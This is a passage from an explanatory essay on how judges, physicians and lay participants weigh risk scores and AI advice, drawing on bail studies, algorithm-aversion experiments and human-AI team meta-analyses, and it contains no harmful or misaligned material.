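Soon after an arrest, American judges decide the terms on which the defendant can be released before trial. They can release the defendant without payment, set conditions such as regular check-ins, or require cash bail, a deposit the defendant loses by not returning to court. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. In many places judges also see a risk score, which predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Researchers call either outcome misconduct.

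Most of these scores are much simpler than a neural network. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the one that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which a clerk could add up by hand. A pending case added seven points, a past conviction for escape added three, and the lack of a settled local address added two. Even with a simple score, the judge still has to combine a prediction with other evidence, as the radiologists did.

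### What the records leave out

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 commit misconduct. Following a risk score would also have led to 80 releases, including 70 of the same people. Of those 70, 9 commit misconduct, and the other ten people the judge released account for the remaining 4. Under the score, those ten would have been replaced by ten people the judge jailed, and we don't know how they would have behaved if released. If none of the jailed ten had committed misconduct, the score's total would be 9, and if all of them had, it would be 19. The judge's 13 is within that range, so we can't tell from the records whether following the score would have led to less misconduct.

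This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. The judge may have jailed the ten because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. They would then be riskier than released defendants with the same scores, and assuming that both groups would have behaved alike would make the algorithm look too good.

The most cautious remedy is to report the whole range from 9 to 19. Ranges like this require no assumptions about the missing outcomes, but they can be too wide to be useful. When Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this method on a large city's bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

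Differences between judges offer a better remedy. Some courts assign cases in rotation, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, her records show how people with low scores behave, including those whom stricter judges would have jailed. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can plot the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

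Even if we knew every outcome, a judge who disagreed with the score would not necessarily be wrong about the risk. The judge may believe the prediction but accept more risk than the people who set the cut-off. We can correct for this by comparing the judge and the score at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, we compare those defendants with the 80% who have the lowest scores. But the judge may also care about something the score doesn't predict, such as how jail would affect the defendant's children, and matching release rates can't correct for that.

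### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of what an algorithm could achieve. They trained gradient-boosted trees on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court, so this was the main outcome they predicted.

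The researchers first took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. They used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. Because all of these defendants had actually been released, the researchers knew whether each one had missed court. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

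They then simulated letting the algorithm decide whom to jail across the whole city. If it had jailed as many people as the judges did, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

These larger numbers depend on more assumptions. The simulation estimates how jailed defendants would have behaved, mainly from released defendants with similar records. It also assumes that the algorithm's ranking decides every case, whereas in courts a person still decides. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes could be explained by other aims they had, although Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities.

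The simulation holds the number of jailed people fixed, so a judge who was merely more cautious or lenient than the algorithm would not produce this result. The New York judges therefore seem to have misjudged who was risky. But they hadn't seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study can't show what weight they would have given them.

### A city where most judges' overrides made things worse

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who were given pretrial risk scores in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the country to adopt them. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, who made up 16% of the total.

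The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that contained the scores, the facts used to calculate them, and details the algorithm didn't use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and researchers could see most of the information the judges saw, so the city is an unusually good place to look for errors.

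The researchers used extrapolation to estimate how many people would commit misconduct if the judges released everyone below a given score. They did this for a range of scores to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

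They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The estimated rate for all defendants, released or jailed, was 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges would have been jailing the safer people. But a small error in the 14.7% would change the 9% a lot, and the data are also consistent with no difference between released and jailed defendants. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90%, so the finding that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain.

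The main finding held up under several changes to the method:

| Version of the analysis | Judges who do worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% |
| Extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge, with bounds for the rest | at least 87% |
| Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society | 91% |
| Comparing judges with a machine learning algorithm instead of the city's score | 95% |

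Another possible explanation is that judges were pursuing aims the law didn't permit. The researchers split cases separately by the defendant's race, age and education, and by the seriousness of the charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so less accurate judges don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for fairness. These checks can't exclude every hidden aim, because a judge who tried to spare parents of small children, for example, would still look like a poor predictor.

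### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half, so this wasn't just luck. The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, and they had similar experience and political affiliations. A career in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that clearly mattered. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

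Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way but differed in how they used other information. Compared with the better judges, the weaker judges were harsher toward people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient toward people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

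Unrelated cases also affected the judges' decisions. In the four shifts after hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often, while the better judges' release rate barely changed. Among all judges, the drop was 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they released did not measurably fall, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have targeted the riskier defendants.

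The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. The researchers modeled the judges' usual habits and calculated what the misconduct rate would have been if the judges had always followed those habits. The judges' consistent use of the recorded information explained only about 1 of the 3.5 points. The rest therefore came from inconsistency, or from impressions that the reports didn't capture. This looks more like giving too much weight to one's own evidence, as the fact-checkers did, than like a general refusal to listen to the algorithm.

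The better judges' advantage may come partly from the release conditions they set, not just from better predictions. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or testing, and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. The method treats a defendant's risk as the same whatever conditions the judge sets. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some judges may have done well by helping the people they released rather than by choosing them better.

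### Young offenders in Virginia

Judges can legitimately have several aims in sentencing, including punishment that fits the offender's culpability. Virginia gives its judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent offenses, and Stevenson and Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. In response to the scores, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable reduction in reoffending or incarceration, and racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the score most.

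The score achieved so little partly because judges were systematically lenient toward young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to have high scores. Youth is also a traditional reason for mercy, because many people consider the young less responsible for their actions. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose a short sentence.

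A study that measured only reoffending would count this as a prediction error. It would also overestimate what the score could achieve, because judges are unwilling to act on one of its most informative inputs. The Virginia overrides are therefore weak evidence that judges gave the score the wrong weight.

### A recommendation without new information

Judges can also respond to an algorithm without changing their minds about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested this in Kentucky, where judges already saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but the method of calculating the score stayed the same.

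Before the law, judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. Albright compared people just below the cut-off for high risk, for whom judges now received a lenient recommendation, with people just above it, for whom they didn't. Lenient decisions rose by about 40% just below the cut-off. Some of this increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, since the law also required them to consider those levels. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

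Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. People can see a judge's mistake when someone the judge released commits a crime, but not when the judge jails someone who would have behaved well. After the law took effect, a judge who released the wrong person could point out that the legislature had recommended it.

The threshold formula from the radiology example illustrates this. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and feels that a mistaken release is five times as bad as needless bail. The threshold for setting bail is odds of 1 to 5, or a 17% chance, so the judge sets bail. If the recommendation makes the judge fear less blame, so that a mistaken release seems only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25% and the judge sets no bail, even though the judge still believes the chance of misconduct is 20%. Someone who saw only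 the decisions might conclude that the judge had started to trust the algorithm more.

The Kentucky data don't completely rule out that judges changed their beliefs about risk. Judges saw the word "moderate" rather than a probability, so the recommendation may have led some to think moderate risk was lower than they had assumed. Others may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. But lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with misdemeanor charges and no risk factors, who were obviously low-risk before the law.

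Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably responding to the greater political risk of a mistaken release, since an approaching election gives them no obvious reason to believe the algorithm more.

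### The randomized trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score by giving it to judges at random. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It combines age with eight facts about the charge and criminal record, and a local formula turns the result into a recommendation for cash bail or for a "signature bond," which requires no deposit. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the court officials who conduct first hearings saw the score in a random half of cases. (They are called commissioners, but the studies mostly call them judges.)

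PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in the county for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanor cases, one involving a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail. The commissioner called the decision "a close call" and followed the assessment's recommendation of a signature bond.

The score did influence decisions. The table uses figures for 1,891 first arrests from an early analysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

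| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge signature bond, score cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, score signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges' disagreements with the risk score fell from 30.1% of cases to 24.5% when they were shown it. They set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score, so it had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

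It is hard to tell whether these changes were improvements because nobody knows which of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it, a problem called selective labels. But because the county assigned the score at random, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Suppose that share is 75 out of every 100. If judges without the score give signature bonds to 60 of those 75, and judges with the score give them to 57, the score has caused three more needless uses of cash bail per 100 people. The result would be the same if the share were 80, because only the difference between 60 and 57 matters. The advantage of a randomized trial is that this comparison requires no assumptions about what judges know or want.

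In the published version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report that the score didn't significantly change the number of needless uses of cash bail, the number of signature bonds followed by a new arrest, or the total of the two. The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found new arrests in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. It also found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

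### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how well it would have done. They could see what happened after a judge chose a signature bond when the score recommended cash bail. But when a judge set cash bail against the score's recommendation, they couldn't see what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

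They found that following the score alone would have caused substantially more needless cash bail than the judges did. As the table shows, it would have meant cash bail for the 20.7% of people to whom only the judges gave signature bonds, and no cash bail for the 9.4% on whom only the judges imposed it. Even if bail was needless for every one of the 9.4%, following the score would cause more needless bail as long as more than 45% of the first group had no new arrest. That is very likely, since only about 25% of all the people in the data had one.

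This result mostly reflects the cut-off for recommending cash bail. The score recommended it in about 36% of cases and judges set it in about 25%, so following the score alone would have been harsher. Unlike the studies of New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare judges with the score at the same rate of cash bail. A judge who overrode the score may have accepted its estimate of the risk but considered the county's formula too strict. The trial therefore can't show that judges ranked defendants better than the score would.

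Which policy is better also depends on how bad each error is. With new arrests as the outcome, the judges were clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the bounds don't show which is better, so the question remains open for the many people who would consider a new crime the worse error.

The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same facts the score uses. It too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. Because the model had so little information about each person, the result is stronger evidence of a harsh default than of what a current model could do with the full case file.

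### Why Dane County and New York differ

The New York simulation replaced the judges' ranking of defendants with the algorithm's. In Dane County, judges who saw the score still went against it in about a quarter of cases, so even a highly accurate score would have had limited influence. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in court, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

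The Dane County score also doesn't seem to have predicted missed court dates very well. Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. They consider this one of the two most likely reasons why the trial found no benefit. The mid-Atlantic city's point system was simple too, yet it was nearly as accurate as a machine learning algorithm. But that city had built its score from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used a national one. If a score predicts little, a judge who mostly ignores it is giving it roughly the right weight.

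The Wisconsin commissioner may also have had better evidence than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Lawyers for both sides argued about bail before the commissioner decided, whereas the judges generally decided from the written report before speaking to anyone.

The other likely reason, according to Danser and colleagues, is that cash bail did little to prevent misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. The New York simulation, by contrast, compared release with jail, and people in jail can't skip court dates. Better predictions prevent more misconduct when the judge's decision has a large effect on it.

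### What bail would change

The small effect of bail points to a gap in all of these scores, which predict what a person will do if released without conditions but not what bail would change. Suppose one defendant has a 40% risk of misconduct with or without bail, while another has a risk of 20% without bail and 5% with it. The first has the higher score, but bail lowers the risk only for the second. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing decisions by what would happen under each option, including the burden of bail on the defendant. A judge could be right to set bail for the second defendant and not the first, even though the first has the higher risk score.

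Imai and colleagues apply the framework to a second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were far harsher than the score's recommendations. Without seeing the score, they set cash bail for about 80% of the people recommended for release on their own recognizance, meaning without a deposit. When they saw the score, they still set cash bail for about 72%.

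The judges may have noticed some risks that the score missed. Among people the score would have recommended releasing, but whose judges hadn't seen it, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those not given it. But the difference could also come from the effects of bail itself. The judges overruled nearly three quarters of the recommendations to release, which is too many to be only exceptions for unusual defendants. They seem to have followed a different policy about when to require bail, and a more accurate score would not necessarily change that.

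## Following the AI too little and too much in other tasks

Radiologists, fact-checkers and judges all went against AI predictions in cases where following them would have given better results. Part of the reason may be that people discount advice in general, including advice from other people. When two equally informed people estimate a quantity, each would usually do best to move halfway to the other's estimate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reviews research in which people typically moved only 30 to 35% of the way. Researchers therefore have to compare how people respond to algorithmic and human advice of the same quality to find out whether they treat algorithms differently.

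### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well past business school students had done, using data from their applications. A statistical model predicted more accurately than the participants from the same data. Some participants first saw how the model's predictions for 15 students compared with the true results. Others saw this comparison for their own predictions, for both or for neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

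People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The same thing happened across five studies, including one in which the alternative was another participant's predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and so avoid using the algorithm. They call this "algorithm aversion."

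Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave all of them the same advice (163 pounds) and let them revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for people who read that it came from an algorithm and 0.30 for the others. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one. The label had a similar effect on forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 researchers whom the team asked to predict the attraction result expected people to prefer the human advice.

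The two sets of experiments differ mainly in whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. The participants who guessed weights knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Logg and colleagues point out that in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than the human forecaster. Those experiments therefore show how people treat an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although other researchers often cite them as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms.

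How strongly people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated one of the earlier tasks without showing anyone the model's record, and people's preference for the algorithm was weaker over their own estimate than over a stranger's. The type of response a study asks for can exaggerate the difference further. Someone who would move 45% of the way to an algorithm's estimate might still pick their own every time if they had to choose between the two, and a researcher would then record no use of the algorithm.

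People can also prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still give it too little weight. The advice of 163 pounds was the average guess of 415 people, and the correct answer was 164. An average of so many guesses is usually much more accurate than one person's guess, so the advice deserved a weight close to 1, and 0.45 was far too low.

### Are people with an AI better than either alone?

The experiments above used simple tasks and simple algorithms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 results, which the researchers made comparable by dividing each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores. A result of 0.5 therefore means a difference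 of half a standard deviation.

People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The second figure depends heavily on which was better: the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

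| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. People judging hotel reviews could have reached 73% accuracy by always copying the AI, but overriding it made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

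A simpler explanation also fits the pattern. Suppose a person always moves 35% of the way to the AI's estimate, and the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the person's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5, the final estimate has a typical error of 6.7, which is worse than the AI alone. If the person's typical error is 5 and the AI's is 10, the final estimate has a typical error of 4.8, slightly better than the person alone. The pattern appears even though the person shows no skill in deciding when to trust the AI.

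The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular system, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. In most of the experiments, people chose between fixed options, and the average was −0.27. In the few where people created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, though this was not clearly different from zero. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because it sets each pair against whichever of its two members scored higher in the experiment. That favors the member that was lucky, especially when the two are about equally good.

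Two years later, the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35. The two analyses share almost no papers, so their agreement is good evidence that the problem did not disappear when AI became more capable. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked the AI agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

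### Using the same weight in every case

A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, even if they give its predictions a sensible weight on average. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. People take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use roughly the same weight every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

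Suppose a store manager and an algorithm each forecast a product's sales for two different weeks. Both times, the algorithm predicts 100 units and the manager predicts 140. In the first week, the manager uses only the same sales history as the algorithm and reads it less well, so the best forecast is 100. In the second, the manager knows about a street festival outside the store, which the algorithm has no data on, and the best forecast is 140.

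| Week | Best weight on the algorithm | Best forecast | Forecast with a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1 | 100 | 120 |
| Festival week | 0 | 140 | 120 |

The manager follows the algorithm too little in the ordinary week and too much in the festival week, and each forecast is off by 20 units. But the best weights for the two weeks average 0.5, the weight the manager used, so researchers who looked only at the average weight would miss both errors.

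Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether people give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the algorithm's predictions in view. They tended to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

A constant multiplier can be correct. In the log-odds formula, an ideal reasoner multiplies every independent signal by 1, because weak evidence already has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so changes the answer very little. A weighted average of two finished estimates doesn't automatically account for the strength of the evidence behind each one. The manager's 140 is the same number whether it comes from knowledge of the festival or a poor reading of old sales figures, so the manager has to adjust the weight.

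The people who judged ages from photographs, by contrast, responded to the AI much more in some cases than in others. Their response depended mainly on whether the AI contradicted a belief they were sure of, which is a poor guide to how much they knew.

### Forecasts with company and personal AI

Workers may now get a recommendation from their employer's software and then ask an assistant such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, simulated this situation in a game with 69 participants in a university course. The participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. They made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The advice was a number chosen beforehand and labeled as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

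The researchers measured the weight participants gave the advice in two ways. They calculated a pooled weight, which is the single number that best explained all the revisions together. They also calculated each participant's average weight of advice and then averaged those across participants.

| Source of the advice | Pooled weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
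| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The company AI ranks first by pooled weight but last by average weight. The rankings differ because the pooled weight depends mostly on rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. For example, someone who ignores advice 10 units away and moves 70 units toward advice 100 units away has an average weight of 0.35 but a pooled weight of 0.69. The participants therefore seem to have moved a larger share of the distance when the advice was further away.

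The AI advice appears to have had roughly as much influence as the human expert's. Neither column establishes that people trusted one source more than another, because the pooled weights are uncertain (the 95% interval for the company AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79) and participants saw the sources in the same order, with different tasks.

When participants saw advice from both the company AI and the personal AI, they gave about 37% of the weight to the company AI's advice, 28% to the personal AI's and 35% to their own first forecast. They probably gave their own forecast too much weight. In a later part of the game, when the company AI gave its normal advice, their final forecasts were off by 30.3 units on average, while a simple average of the two AI recommendations would have been off by 25.0.

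People can also neglect an AI by not looking at its advice. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it. Some had tried and run out of time. An average weight calculated only from rounds with visible advice would not reflect how often participants went without it.

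### Labels on news stories

Underweighting was much clearer in an experiment on false news. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed data in which groups of 11 people judged one after another whether a news story was real. In some groups, each person recorded a first impression and then saw an AI's verdict along with the judgments of the people before them. The AI was right about 75% of the time, while people's first impressions were right only 51.5% of the time.

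On the log-odds scale, one verdict from this AI contains about 18 times as much evidence as one such impression. The participants gave the AI about half the weight of their own impression (0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.67). Small changes in people's accuracy change the ratio of 18 a lot. It would fall to 5.5 if they were right 55% of the time, but even then the participants would have given the AI far too little weight.

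Participants differed widely in ways the average doesn't show. About 46% gave their own impression much more weight than the AI, while about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as themselves. The remaining third didn't fit clearly into either group.

When people simply repeat an AI's verdict, those who come after them can mistake the repetitions for separate opinions. Fifty people can agree on a label this way without adding any evidence for it. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, where individuals were right 70% of the time, trusting a weak AI too much was worse than having no AI. With an AI that was right 55% of the time, the group's eventual consensus was right about 77% of the time if people considered the AI less reliable than their own impressions, and 55% of the time if they considered it more reliable.

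### Wrong answers to questions people would have skipped

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied overweighting with questions chosen so that the AI would get them wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. People rarely write about such details online, and the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong.

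In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repetition with wrong answers prepared in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%.

A later experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, access to the AI reduced the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Other participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with access to the AI asked it slightly less often than unpaid participants did and got 17% right, compared with 33% for paid participants without access. They still almost never declined to answer.

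These participants clearly gave the AI more weight than the Bayesian benchmark would, because the benchmark accounts for how unreliable the AI was on these questions. It is less clear whether they were being unreasonable, since they may have had good experiences with AI on other subjects and had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions on which it was unreliable. Several newer models the researchers tried were often right on most of the questions. The experiments therefore show how people respond when an AI is wrong, but not how often AI is wrong in ordinary use.

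People knew very little in both experiments, yet they followed the AI readily here and much less in the news experiment, probably because they noticed their ignorance only here. People know when they can't remember the color of a uniform, but a news story usually seems plausible or implausible, and that impression feels like evidence even if it is almost worthless.

### Physicians with language models

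Results for physicians, who have expertise of their own, depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

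The trial can't establish that the physicians ignored good advice. The researchers gave GPT-4 each full case with a carefully written prompt, while the physicians decided for themselves what to ask, so some of them may never have seen the answers behind GPT-4's high score. As in the city manager game, the result is the same whether people don't obtain the advice or don't use it.

A second trial by many of the same researchers was more favorable. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, including which tests and treatments to choose. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but only about as high as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that their own knowledge added anything to its answers.

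### When each error appears

Expertise tends to make people follow an algorithm less. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied less on algorithmic advice than members of the public and were less accurate as a result. But experts can also have better reasons to disagree with an algorithm. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants, so inexperienced people don't necessarily use it well.

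AI advice also has more influence when people see it before forming their own impression. In the news experiment, the AI's verdict had as much influence as 6.1 earlier judgments by other people when participants saw it first, compared with 3.5 when they saw it afterwards. Whether people ask for the advice makes less difference. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically, the share of questions that unpaid participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, much as it had when participants requested the AI's answer themselves.

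Feedback can make people's use of a model worse or better. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people who saw a model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it was still the better choice. Yet *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyzed the experiments in the first meta-analysis, found that people working with an AI got better results in experiments that gave them feedback about outcomes, particularly if the AI also explained its predictions. Both findings can be true, because a few visible errors may be enough to make someone abandon a model, while feedback on many individual cases may teach them when it is likely to be wrong. But the reanalysis compares experiments that also differed in other ways, so feedback may not have caused the better results.

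The gap in accuracy between the person and the AI probably matters most, because the same weight can be too low for an accurate AI and too high for an inaccurate one. A person who learned to work with a weak AI and kept the same habits as it improved would therefore follow it too much at first and too little later.

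## Good reasons to discount an AI prediction

When researchers say that a doctor gave an AI too little weight, they usually know how accurate the AI was on the patients in the study, which the doctor didn't know. A patient may differ from those in the training data, or the software may have malfunctioned. So some apparent underweighting could be a sensible precaution against problems that the researchers' benchmark leaves out.

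Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model's AUC was 0.63 on their own hospital's patients, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. The model issued alerts for only a third of the patients who developed sepsis and for about 17% of those who didn't, so an alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis.

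Accuracy can also depend heavily on the input. In a 2026 study of language models and chest imaging, model accuracy rose from 27% to 76% with expert-written text descriptions, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press article *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

### How much doubt a low weight requires

Suppose an AI flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 9. But the doctor thinks there is a probability q that something has gone wrong and the AI is flagging half of all patients at random. The likelihood ratio becomes

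[0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q] / [0.1(1 − q) + 0.5q].

The table shows how this affects a patient whose chance of disease was 20% before the flag.

| Chance that the flag is noise (q) | Likelihood ratio | Justified weight on the AI | Probability after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 0.10 | 6.1 | 0.83 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 4.6 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 0.28 | 3.7 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.65 | 1.8 | 0.26 | 31% |

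A 20% chance that the AI's prediction is noise removes almost a third of its evidence in log-odds. But the main estimate of the weight radiologists gave the AI was 0.26, and to justify that, they would have to think it was producing noise about 65% of the time. The estimate from calibrated reports, 0.60, requires only a 28% chance of noise. So whether hedging is a plausible explanation depends a lot on which estimate is right.

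Someone who thinks an AI might be broken should discount its strongest predictions most. If a working AI flagged 99% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 99. With a 20% chance that the AI is broken and flags half of all patients at random, the ratio falls to 8.3, which is less than half as much evidence measured in log-odds. Even if the AI made no errors when working, the ratio would only reach 9, because a broken AI would still flag healthy patients.

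### What the simple model leaves out

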